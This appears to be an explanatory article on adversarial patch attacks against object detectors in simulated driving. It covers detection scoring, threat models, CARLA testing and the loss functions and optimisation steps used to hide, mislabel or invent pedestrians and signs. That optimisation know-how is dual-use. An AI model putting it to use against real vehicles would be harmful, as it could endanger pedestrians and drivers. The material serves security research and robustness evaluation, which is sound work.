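# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors in simulated driving: threat models, attack success and mean average precision

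## What is an adversarial patch attack, and why is it tested in a driving simulator?

An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern computed to cause errors in a vision model when the pattern appears in the camera image. Some patches look like squares of coloured noise, while others pass for graffiti or a picture of a flower. An attacker can print one and fix it to a road sign, a billboard, the back of a truck or a T-shirt. The pattern reaches the car's software through the car's own camera, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the car or its software.

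In driving, the usual target is the object detector, the software that finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in each camera frame. Researchers often test these attacks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, instead of on a road. Understanding these tests requires knowing what a detector outputs and how researchers decide that it has made a mistake.

### What a detector puts out

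An object detector locates and labels the individual objects in an image, whereas an image classifier gives the whole image one label. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, gives the standard description of a detection as a box around the supposed object, a label, and a score for the model's confidence in that label. For example, a detector might output "person, 0.91", followed by four numbers that define the box.

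Object detectors first predict far more boxes than there are objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe the process for YOLO v2, a fast detector that processes each image in a single pass. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, for a total of 1,805. Each box has a position, a size, a probability that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 labels. The software multiplies the object probability by the highest label probability and discards the box if the product is below a threshold, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 0.1.

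The remaining boxes tend to cluster, several to an object, because slightly shifted rectangles around the same pedestrian all score well. Most detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. In a face-finding example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this step reduces 60 raw detections to two, one for each face. Some recent detectors do not use non-maximum suppression. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), the designers of YOLOv10 trained part of the network to give a single matched prediction per object, so that no duplicates need to be removed.

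### How researchers score a detection

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose a pedestrian fills a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 pixels too low. The two rectangles overlap in an area of 30 by 90 pixels, or 2,700 pixels. Each covers 4,000 pixels, so together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,700 = 5,300. The IoU is 2,700 / 5,300, or about 0.51. If the box were 20 pixels too far to the right with no vertical error, the overlap would be 2,000 pixels, the union 6,000 and the IoU 0.33.

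Researchers compare each detection with the ground-truth boxes, the rectangles that mark where the objects really are. The usual threshold is an IoU of 0.5, so the first box in the example barely passes and the second fails. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes the greedy matching procedure. A detection counts as a true positive if it has the right label, overlaps a ground-truth box by at least the threshold, and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. Any other detection is a false positive, even a perfectly accurate second box around a pedestrian already detected. A real object with no matching detection is a false negative.

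*VATLD* (2020), a paper on traffic-light detection, gives an example in which an image contains three traffic lights and the detector returns four boxes. Two boxes pass the threshold and count as true positives, the other two count as false positives, and one light is missed. True negatives are not counted, because an image contains an almost endless number of empty rectangles that the detector correctly ignores. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual overall score for a detector, is therefore based on true positives, false positives and missed objects.

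### From classifiers to detectors

Adversarial patches were first used to attack image classifiers. Most earlier adversarial images altered every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead replaced one region of the image with a clearly visible patch. In its best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled an image of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker on the table, it labelled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence.

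The same sticker worked on new scenes because Brown and colleagues had optimised it over many images, positions, sizes and angles at once. They also inserted a photograph of a real toaster as a control, and it was far less effective than the patch. They argued that a classifier can give only one answer per image, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. A detector can label several objects in one image, so they expected it to label the patch as a toaster and still detect everything else as usual.

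Detectors seemed harder to attack for other reasons too. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on stop signs that another group had built to defeat a classifier. (Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then labels each one.) Both still recognised the signs. The classifier had received an image cropped to the sign and resized to fit. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and the box it draws is imprecise, so a pattern has to keep working as the box shifts and as the sign's size, angle and lighting change.

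Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, then tried the toaster patch on detectors. It failed, and in their example image Faster R-CNN still identified every object. They attributed the failure to the roughly 20,000 regions that Faster R-CNN considers per image, because the attack has to succeed on a great many of them, whereas an attack on a classifier has only one target. Their own patch, DPatch, was the first designed for detectors, and they optimised it to attack the boxes and labels together. A 40-by-40-pixel square in the corner of each test photograph cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to 2.9%.

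That result contradicted what Brown and colleagues had expected, at least for patches designed to attack a detector. The square patch in the corner covered almost nothing of interest, yet the detector missed objects elsewhere in the picture. However, Liu and colleagues tested the patch only digitally, by pasting it onto finished photographs, so the test didn't include the duller colours of a printed patch or the changing view from an approaching car. The same year, Eykholt and colleagues tested a physical attack by covering a stop sign with an adversarial poster and filming it outdoors. YOLO v2 failed to detect the sign in 72.5% of the frames.

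### Three errors on one street

A car is approaching a junction where a pedestrian waits at the kerb beside a stop sign. A parked car stands further on, and behind them is a billboard. Normally, the detector correctly reports the pedestrian, the sign and the parked car. A patch can disrupt this output in three ways.

In a disappearance, the detector produces no box under any label for a real object, such as a pedestrian wearing a patterned shirt. In a misclassification, the box is in the right place but the label is wrong, such as when a stop sign is labeled as a traffic light. In a hallucination, the detector produces a box for an object that does not exist, such as a second stop sign where there is only a billboard.

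| Scene | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Disappearance of the pedestrian | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop sign labelled "traffic light" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop sign hallucinated on the billboard | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A misclassified object counts as two errors, a false positive for the wrong label and a false negative for the missing correct label. An object that disappears from the detector's output produces the same false negative, although a car that detects an obstacle but mislabels it is in a very different situation from one that detects an empty road.

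The names for these attacks vary between papers. Eykholt and colleagues call them "disappearance" and "creation" attacks, while *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) uses "hiding" and "appearing" for much the same pair.

Real attacks can also be hard to categorize. In one of the DPatch examples, YOLO misses a bicycle and returns the labels "sofa" and "person" instead. By the definitions above, the bicycle has disappeared and the new labels are hallucinations rather than misclassifications, because the predicted box has shrunk to a dot that doesn't locate any object.

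Attacks printed on clothing are similarly hard to classify. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) puts a disguised stop-sign pattern on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians to make a car's software detect a stop sign. This stop sign is a hallucination rather than a mislabelled pedestrian, because its box overlaps too little with the pedestrian's. For example, if the print measures 20 by 30 pixels on a pedestrian of 40 by 100, a box drawn tightly around the print has an IoU of only 0.15 with the pedestrian's box. The detector may well report the pedestrian correctly at the same time.

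### Why the tests run in a simulator

Most tests with real objects have been small. For *Seeing isn't Believing*, the researchers bought a stop sign, attached stickers cut from a printed sheet, and shot videos. Eykholt and colleagues tested at distances of up to 30 feet and left moving vehicles for later research.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), who introduced the CARLA simulator, point out that equipping and running even one robotic car takes considerable money and labour, which puts road testing beyond most research groups. They add that some situations are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out in front of the car. Testing a patch meant to hide pedestrians from a detector could put real pedestrians in similar danger.

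A road test is hard to repeat exactly, even for a careful, well-funded team. Between drives, the sun moves, a van may park in front of the sign, and the car follows a slightly different path. If the detector misses the sign on the second drive, the cause could be the patch or the glare.

CARLA removes most of this uncertainty. The experimenter places a virtual camera on a virtual car and chooses the street, the traffic, the weather and the time of day. Dosovitskiy and colleagues released it with two towns and 18 combinations of light and weather. According to the CARLA project, the current release has 15 maps and can replay a recorded simulation exactly. For every frame it also supplies the true depth and the true category of each part of the image. (Much of the published attack research used older versions with plainer graphics, so the look of the current release is a poor guide to what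 those detectors saw.)

The simulator also removes the need to draw ground-truth boxes by hand, as someone must for real video. Every simulated object already has a three-dimensional box, and CARLA's *Bounding boxes* tutorial shows how to project it into the camera image. However, an object hidden behind a wall also has a box, and counting it as a miss would unfairly lower the detector's score.

CARLA-GeAR, a toolbox from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, uses this control to save images of scenes in CARLA with an optimised patch on a billboard or the back of a truck. It then generates the same scenes from the same random seeds, once with a random pattern in place of the patch and once with no patch. Comparing the images with the optimised patch to those with no patch gives the total damage. If the random pattern does as much harm as the optimised patch, the optimisation has added nothing.

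A simulator also lets researchers test many combinations of conditions without having to wait for weather such as fog, as they would on a real road. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) built a test system on CARLA's scenery with ten pairings of scene and object, nine kinds of weather, five camera paths, four optimisation methods and three detectors. They ran a sample of 100 from the 5,400 possible combinations.

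The simulator has two main limits. Its images are artificial, and *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists simplified physics and low visual realism among the causes of the "reality gap" between simulated and real driving. Its original towns were also made from scratch by digital artists and match no real place, so nobody can check a result with a real camera at the same corner. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) notes that many simulator datasets lack real counterparts. Some groups have begun to rebuild real districts inside CARLA, and the district in *DrivIng* (2026) covers six by four kilometres and has more than 10,000 traffic signs.

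## What is the attacker assumed to want, know and control?

Every test of an adversarial patch makes assumptions about what the attacker wants, what they know about the car's software, and what they can do to the scene. Security researchers call these assumptions the threat model. A detector that withstands a printed poster may fail badly against an attacker who can redraw the poster for every camera frame, so a score means little unless the study states its threat model.

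### What the attacker wants

The narrowest goal is to hide one kind of object and leave the rest of the detector's output alone. *The Translucent Patch* (2021) used a see-through patch on the camera's lens to hide stop signs from the detector YOLOv5. The detector's average precision for stop signs, the single-class score that goes into mAP, fell by about 42% in both digital and physical tests, but it still detected other kinds of object well. Such a fault could be hard to notice because the detector still appears to work.

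Other attackers want to disable object detection altogether. This is the attacker's goal in a satellite-image test described in *Scenarios*, the page that documents the threat model for each test in Armory. Armory is the software test bed of GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on protecting AI systems from deception.

An attacker may also want the detector to mislabel an object. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make a car mistake a pedestrian sign for a stop sign, so that it would stop and let the attacker's car go first. In DAPRICOT, another Armory test with scenes from CARLA, the goal is to create a false object by making the detector locate the patch and label it as an everyday object.

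The least specific goal is to degrade the detector through any mixture of missed objects, wrong labels and false boxes. An attacker with this goal can succeed without hiding any pedestrians from it.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector, including its weights, and can calculate how a small change to any pixel of the patch would alter the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access, so they often optimise the patch against a surrogate, a similar detector they do have, and hope that the patch also works on the target.

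In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the attacker loses this way. They optimised patches on pairs of detectors chosen from YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, which is a single-pass detector like YOLOv5. They then measured the mAP of all three on ordinary photographs with a patch pasted over the objects, where a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

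| Patch optimised on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% (unseen) |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9% (unseen) | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2% (unseen) | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| None (plain white patch) | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |

Every optimised patch did far more damage than the white one, even to the detector left out of the optimisation. Access to the target detector usually helped, but by varying amounts. SSD scored 21.0% against one patch optimised on it, 29.0% against the other, and 32.1% against the patch made without it. YOLOv5 scored lower against the patch made without it (28.2%) than against one of the two optimised on it (33.1%). The label "black-box" is therefore too vague by itself, and researchers also need to name their surrogate detectors. All three detectors are public research models, and a manufacturer's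 private detector might differ from them more than they differ from each other.

An attacker can know the detector but little about the rest of the car's setup, such as the camera's height, the resolution of its images, the presence of other sensors and the use of a defence, all of which affect whether a patch works. Chahe and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the detector but could not see the victim's camera images during the attack, and had to estimate positions with its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Armory's documentation also describes an intermediate "grey-box" case, in which the attacker optimises against the undefended model and the tester then applies the result to the defended one.

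### What the attacker controls

Studies usually limit the size of the patch, because a large enough sheet would hide an object from anyone. Armory's satellite tests limit the patch to 25% of the image for scene classification. For object detection, it must be smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, in images 300 to 500 pixels on each side. Pixel limits suit satellite images because they show the ground at a fairly constant scale. On a street, a poster that fills 20 pixels at a distance may fill 200 as the car passes it, so it helps if a driving study also states the patch's physical size.

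Printers cannot reproduce every colour that an image file can hold, so an attacker who ignores this limit may optimise a pattern that no printer can make. The threat model must also specify whether the attacker can change the pattern after attaching it. For an ordinary printed patch, Yuan and Zhang (2026) state in *AdvScene* that the attacker optimises it once, attaches it to an object, and cannot adapt it afterwards or vary it between views. The attacker then has little control over the camera's distance and angle.

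The access an attacker needs depends partly on where the patch goes. If it goes on the target itself, such as a stop sign or the vehicle the attacker wants to hide, the attacker must be able to reach that object. The patch also covers part of the object, which could itself hinder detection, so the study needs a control patch, such as a plain white one.

Lan, Choong and colleagues (2024) built CARLA-A3, a toolkit for testing malicious traffic signs in CARLA, which they presented in a short *Demo* paper. It has five modules:

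- one sets the environment, such as cloud and rain
- one generates the adversarial pattern
- one renders it on the surface of the target object
- one runs the object detector
- one calculates the scores

Because the modules are separate, a tester can change one assumption and keep the others fixed. Lan and colleagues first repeated the same scenario with patches from four attack methods, then compared clean and adversarial stop signs in different weather. The tool makes comparisons fairer, but somebody still has to decide whether a real attacker could make and install a given pattern.

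CARLA-GeAR places patches on billboards and the backs of trucks, where the attacker doesn't have to touch the target. But the patch then has to disrupt detections elsewhere in the image. This is possible in at least some settings. The documentation of HEART, a software library for testing vision models, shows aerial photographs in which a detector misses planes with patches beside them as well as planes with patches on top of them. A patch on a truck can stay in view longer than one on a billboard, because the truck can travel ahead of the victim. A patch on clothing moves with the pedestrian, but the clothing also folds and turns away from the camera.

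A screen carried by another car gives the attacker the most control. Chahe and colleagues mounted one on a small robot car, in physical tests rather than in CARLA. Before the attack, they recorded the positions of the screen and the traffic sign relative to the victim's camera, clustered the recordings by distance, and optimised a separate patch for each cluster. During the attack, the screen displayed the patch that matched the victim's current position.

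They also assumed that the victim would compare its camera detections with its own lidar. A stop sign reported in the wrong place might fail that check, so they optimised the patch to increase the average of this product over the predicted boxes that overlap the real sign:

probability of "stop sign" × probability of an object × IoU with the real sign's box

With both probabilities at 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, the product is about 0.65. If the box moves until the IoU is 0.1, the product drops to about 0.08, even with both probabilities still at 0.9. The attack therefore aims to place the wrong label where the lidar finds a real sign.

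### The threat scenario in Armory's CARLA test

In Armory's documentation from January 2022, the attacker's goal is "to degrade the performance of an object detector" by inserting patches. The detector is trained to find vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in synthetic street scenes. Each of the dataset's 165 images has a plain green area, or green screen, marking where the patch will go.

The green screen fixes the patch's size, shape and position, which differ from image to image, so the attacker chooses only the pattern. The dataset also includes lighting information, which the tester can use to adjust the patch's colours so that it looks as if it had been printed and placed in the scene.

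The scenario is less explicit about the attacker's knowledge. For several other tests, the same documentation specifies white-box and black-box attacks, but the CARLA entry contains neither term. It does specify that defences will face adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. (Confusingly, the same entry also calls the patches "adaptive", apparently because the tester can change them, unlike the printed patches in an older dataset of photographs.)

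The October 2022 version of Armory's *Scenarios* describes a different threat model. Its CARLA detection entry no longer includes the line about adaptive attacks. For detectors that combine a colour image with a depth image, the attacker may now alter both, whereas the January rules allowed changes only to the colour image. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* lists a depth change of 3 metres in its settings for the street-level tests. A flat poster could not shift a depth reading that far, so the newer attacker is stronger in at least this respect, although the documentation calls its patches "physical-like".

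Because the attacker's goal here is to degrade the detector, an attack can score as a success whether or not the detector still finds the pedestrians. In one of these street-level baseline tests, the average number of false boxes per image rose from about 4 to about 43, which counts as success under this threat model.

### One patch for each image, or one patch for all

Armory's documentation doesn't state outright whether the attacker in the CARLA detection test optimises a new patch for every image. In the January version, the entry for classifying satellite scenes specifies a "universal" attack, made in advance to work on many images, and the entry for recognising actions in video specifies a "per-example" attack. The CARLA detection entry has neither label.

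The attacker in the detection test probably optimises a new patch for each image, though this is an inference. The CARLA video-tracking test requires the attacker to keep the same pattern in every frame of a video, but the detection test has no such rule. The settings file for DAPRICOT, which uses green screens similarly, sets a white-box attack to receive one image at a time.

The difference is large because a printed patch must use the same pattern in every image, even where another pattern would work better. Suppose an attacker has two images with five objects in each. Pattern A hides four objects in the first image and one in the second, while pattern B hides one in the first and four in the second. The attacker hides five of the ten objects by printing either pattern, but eight if they can switch patterns between images.

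The same holds for any number of images. Let L_i(p) be the detector's error on image i when the scene contains patch p. The attacker with one patch looks for the pattern with the highest average error over all n images, and the attacker with a patch per image takes the highest error on each image and averages those:

max over p of (1/n) Σ L_i(p) ≤ (1/n) Σ max over p of L_i(p)

The right-hand side can never be smaller, because the second attacker could always choose the same pattern every time. (This assumes that both attackers find the best pattern, which real optimisation does not guarantee.)

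The per-image attacker also has the advantage that the patch is scored on the same image it was designed on, whereas a printed patch has to work in views its designer never saw. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) illustrated this problem in CARLA with a patch on a wall, meant to confuse software that tracks pedestrians. A patch optimised on one video of a child walking past overfitted to that video. A patch optimised on five videos did better, and one optimised on ten did best, working on different people who walked past from different directions. The paper gave no table of scores for this demonstration, but it shows why a threat model for a printed patch should include the number of training scenes.

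The two attackers also differ in how much time they have. Armory classes the CARLA attacks as "non-real time", so the attacker can take as long as the computation needs, and the baseline attacks run for up to 1,000 or 2,000 optimisation steps. Unlimited time is a reasonable assumption for a poster prepared weeks ahead. On a real street, an attacker who wanted a new pattern for each frame would need to know what the car's camera was about to capture and finish the computation before the car moved on. Chahe and colleagues used a screen, but it only switched between patches prepared in advance.

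### Two attackers on one street

At the junction from the previous section, two hypothetical attackers want the detector to miss the pedestrian at the kerb, and both can use only the billboard.

| | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide the pedestrian | Hide the pedestrian |
| Knowledge of the detector | A public detector as a surrogate | The car's exact detector and any defence |
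| Knowledge of the scene | Photographs of the street from other days | Every camera frame, before the detector processes it |
| Pattern | One poster in printable colours | A new pattern for each frame, in any colour |
| Changes after installation | None | Unlimited |

Suppose that the detector misses the pedestrian in 60% of frames under each attack, and in none when the billboard is plain white. The result for the weak attacker would be alarming, because someone with a printer and the money to rent a billboard might be able to repeat it if the simulated images resemble what a real camera would record.

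The same 60% for the strong attacker would mean that a pattern that hides the pedestrian exists for most frames, possibly a different one for each frame. That would be good evidence of a weakness in the detector, but no evidence that any single poster could exploit it. Hingun (2023) tested patches on *REAP*, a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs in real photographs. With realistic angles and lighting, patches seemed to be a smaller threat than earlier work had suggested, and success in simpler digital simulations did not predict success under those conditions.

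A failed attack, by contrast, is better evidence of robustness when the attacker is strong. If the weak attacker never hides the pedestrian, the surrogate may have been a poor match or the photographs too few, and a better-prepared attacker might succeed with another poster. The strong attacker's failure is more informative because that attacker could have used any poster available to the weak one. Even then, the tester has to show that the optimisation was competent, since a badly tuned attack can miss a pattern that works.

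## How is a patch optimised to hide or mislabel objects?

Optimising a patch is much like training a neural network in reverse. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the output is right. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack as keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image until the output is wrong. A patch attack can adjust only the pixels inside the patch.

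### The optimisation loop

The attacker needs a collection of street images and a detector whose weights they can read, either the target itself or a surrogate. The patch usually begins as random colours. The computer then repeats these steps:

1. Place the current patch in each of a small batch of images, for example on a pedestrian's chest or on a billboard.
2. Transform the patch at random in each image by turning it a few degrees, resizing it, or making it brighter or darker.
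3. Run the detector on the altered images.
4. Calculate the loss, a single number that measures how far the detector's output is from the attacker's goal.
5. Work backwards through the detector and the transformations to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a tiny change in each colour value of the patch.
6. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
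7. Clip the values, so that any value outside the valid range of 0 to 1 returns to the nearest end of it.

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) ran their optimisation loop for 300,000 rounds and kept the best result from five random starts. A single run can settle on a pattern that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

Step 5 works only if the software can calculate a gradient through every operation between the patch and the loss. This is easy for pasting, rotating and brightening, but a game engine such as CARLA's does not provide this gradient.

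In mathematical form, the attacker looks for the patch

p* = argmin over p of E[ L( f(A(p, x, t)), y ) ] + λ R(p)

where:

- p is the patch, a grid of colour values between 0 and 1, and p* is the best one
- x is an image drawn at random from the attacker's collection
- t is a random transformation, including the patch's position
- A(p, x, t) is the image with the transformed patch in it
- f is the detector, with its weights fixed
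- y is the output that the attacker compares with the detector's, such as the label "stop sign" (some losses don't need it)
- L is the loss
- E is the expectation, the average over all images and transformations
- R(p) is a penalty on the patch itself, for example for colours that a printer cannot produce, and λ is the weight of that penalty

Nobody can average over every possible image and transformation, so each round uses a small random sample. A simple version of steps 6 and 7 is then

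p ← clip( p − α · sign(gradient) )

where α is the step size. For a loss that the attacker wants to raise, the minus becomes a plus.

### Why the transformations are random

Averaging over random transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) for attacks on image classifiers. They optimised the colours of a model turtle over random viewpoints, distances and lighting, then 3D-printed it. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

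Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, tested the effect of omitting this variation. They attacked the detector YOLOv3 with a patch meant to hide every object in a photograph, and compared it with a white patch in the same place. A patch optimised only for the centre of the image removed 95% of detections when placed there, but only about 18% when moved by as little as one pixel. A patch optimised at random positions reached 73.5%, so it is somewhat less effective in one position but much more effective elsewhere.

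When the researchers varied only the patch's position during optimisation, the printed patches failed to hide any objects. They then added random changes of hue, brightness, contrast, size and angle. The success rate fell to 56.1%, but the printed patches now hid objects.

The transformations can include folds in clothing or a person's movement. *AdvReal* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) optimised the same patch on flat photographs and on 3D-rendered clothes with wrinkles. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) used animated pedestrians walking through 3D reconstructions of real streets. Its clothing pattern had a success rate of 85.0% against YOLOv5. The rate fell to 59.8% when the pattern was optimised on a single pose, and to 71.2% when the pedestrians' lighting wasn't matched to the street.

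The attacker chooses the range of transformations by guessing what the camera will see. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally required a larger change to the object, so an attacker can't simply include every possible transformation.

### One step in numbers

Suppose the detector has a candidate box around the pedestrian at the kerb. The box's objectness, the estimated probability that it contains any object, is 0.30, and its probability for "person" is 0.90. Its score is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, just above YOLO v2's default reporting threshold, which Eykholt and colleagues give as 0.25.

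The attacker uses objectness as the loss, with a step size of 0.05. This patch has three colour values, whereas a real one has tens of thousands.

| Colour value | Gradient | After the step | After clipping | Effect on objectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.020 |
| 0.30 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.010 |
| 0.02 | +0.1 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.002 |

Each effect is the gradient multiplied by the actual change in the colour value, which is a good approximation for small steps. Together, the effects lower the objectness by 0.032, to 0.268. The score becomes 0.268 × 0.90 = 0.241, and the software discards the box. If no other box around the pedestrian scores above 0.25, the pedestrian disappears from the output, although the detector's confidence has hardly changed.

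The detector would have kept the box at the threshold of 0.1 that Eykholt and colleagues used in their experiments. The version of Faster R-CNN they tested has a default threshold of 0.8, and a box's score can fall below that far more easily. A count of hidden objects therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

### Losses that hide objects

A stop sign remains visible if even one good box around it survives. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used the highest "stop sign" probability in any of YOLO v2's boxes as their loss:

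L = max over all boxes of P(stop sign)

Once the optimiser has lowered the score of the highest-scoring box, another box becomes the highest, and this repeats until every box scores below the threshold.

The attacker's choice of which score to lower also matters. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of their body. They tried lowering the objectness score, the probability of "person", or the product of the two, and pasted the resulting patches onto photographs of pedestrians.

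| Patch | People YOLO v2 still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product | 39.3% |
| Lowers the objectness | 26.5% |

(The first figure is 100% by definition, because the detector's own results on the clean photographs served as the ground truth.)

A loss that lowered only the "person" probability did little more than random noise. Thys and colleagues found that this loss tended to switch the label to another class. One patch they made with the product loss came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector without a "teddy bear" label. A patch that lowers objectness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a replacement label.

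Objectness is still a common choice. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) both describe losses built around it. However, in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the rest of the detector can compensate if an attack lowers only the confidence. They added loss terms that disturb box positions and duplicate removal.

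In video, the average loss can be low even though the detector finds the pedestrian in some frames. If its confidence over three frames is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is only 0.27, but it still finds the pedestrian in the middle frame. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for the difference in confidence between neighbouring frames, which is 0.5 for both pairs here. Their software holds the lower value in each pair fixed, so the optimiser can reduce the penalty only by lowering the 0.6. Removing the penalty reduced the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 74.5%.

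### Losses that mislabel or create objects

To change a label, the attacker raises the score of the wrong label instead of lowering the score of the right one. Brown and colleagues optimised their toaster patch to maximise the average log-probability of "toaster".

To make a detector report an object that isn't there, a patch must produce a box as well as a label. Eykholt and colleagues first raised a box's objectness to 0.2, then raised its probability for "stop sign". The detector reported the box if the product of these two values exceeded 0.1, so the probability had to pass 50%. They put several printed copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary and had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding signs.

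Chow and colleagues showed that the detector's ordinary training loss can produce all three kinds of error. The attacker only has to change the target output used to compute the loss, or maximise the loss instead of minimising it. The table gives their results for one version of YOLOv3 on a standard set of photographs.

| Attack | What the optimiser does | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 83.4% |
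| Hide objects | Minimises the loss for an empty scene | 0.3% |
| Mislabel objects | Minimises the loss for the original boxes with their least likely labels | 1.7% |
| Create objects | Maximises the loss for the original output | 1.4% |

These attacks made tiny changes to every pixel and were optimised separately for each image, so we should not expect a printed patch to do as well. But the table shows that mAP can fall almost to zero whether objects disappear, are mislabelled or are lost among false boxes.

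### Maximising the training loss: DPatch and its successor

The simplest untargeted attack is to make the detector's training loss as large as possible. In YOLOv3, as Chow and colleagues write it out, that loss has four parts:

L = L(object) + λ₁ L(no object) + λ₂ L(box position) + L(label)

The first part of the loss rises when a box that should contain an object has low objectness, and the second when an empty box has high objectness. The other two rise with badly placed boxes and wrong labels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much two of these errors count.

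The optimiser raises whichever part of the detector's loss is easiest to raise. A street scene may have only three objects but thousands of empty candidate boxes, so creating false detections is often an easy way to increase the total loss. Chow and colleagues' attack filled images with false detections in this way.

Patches can cause both kinds of error at once. In digital tests, the patches in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) produced many false detections inside the patch and hid the objects around it. Fixing such a patch to a jeep would therefore not help an attacker hide the jeep.

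DPatch (2018) used the training loss differently. Liu and colleagues' formula for the untargeted attack maximises the loss for the true boxes and labels, but in the procedure they describe, the optimiser minimises the loss with the patch's own rectangle as the only correct answer. The rectangle's label is 0 for an untargeted attack or a chosen class for a targeted one. After the same number of rounds, a patch labelled "cow" reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.4%, while one labelled "boat" reduced it only to 33.5%.

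Lee and Kolter found that DPatch did not clip the patch's colours to the valid range. The pattern that had reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to almost zero was therefore not a valid image, and an attacker could not have printed it.

Lee and Kolter's own attack, which later researchers often call Robust DPatch, directly maximises the loss for the true boxes and labels, clips the colours and uses EOT. They compared the two methods on YOLOv3, first with unclipped colours and the patch in a fixed corner, then with valid colours and random positions, sizes, angles and brightness.

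| Patch | mAP, unclipped and fixed | mAP, clipped and transformed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| DPatch | 9.2% | 39.6% |
| Lee and Kolter's patch | 0.3% | 13.8% |

The two tests differ in more than whether DPatch's colours were clipped to the valid range, so they don't show how much clipping alone weakened it. Lee and Kolter's patch was much stronger than DPatch in both tests.

They suspected that the cause was DPatch's false ground truth, which puts the only "real" object in one cell of YOLO's grid. The loss therefore falls as soon as the detector recognises the patch, even if it still reports everything else. In their own version, every true object contributes to the loss, which is highest when the detector misses them all. Their printed patch suppressed detections of objects it didn't touch, although it had less effect on those further away.

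### Smooth patterns and printable colours

Without added constraints, the optimiser often produces fine, speckled noise. From a distance, several pixels of the patch merge into one pixel of the camera image, and the noise averages out. Eykholt and colleagues found that speckled patterns worked less well, especially from further away.

They therefore added a penalty called total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

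TV(p) = Σ |p(i+1, j) − p(i, j)| + |p(i, j+1) − p(i, j)|

Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel. Three neighbouring pixels with values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 add 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 to the penalty, while values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 add only 0.2. The smoother patterns worked over a longer range.

A separate term, the non-printability score, penalises colours outside the printer's range. It adds up the distance from each pixel to the nearest colour c in a set C of printable ones:

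NPS(p) = Σ over pixels of min over c in C of |p(i, j) − c|

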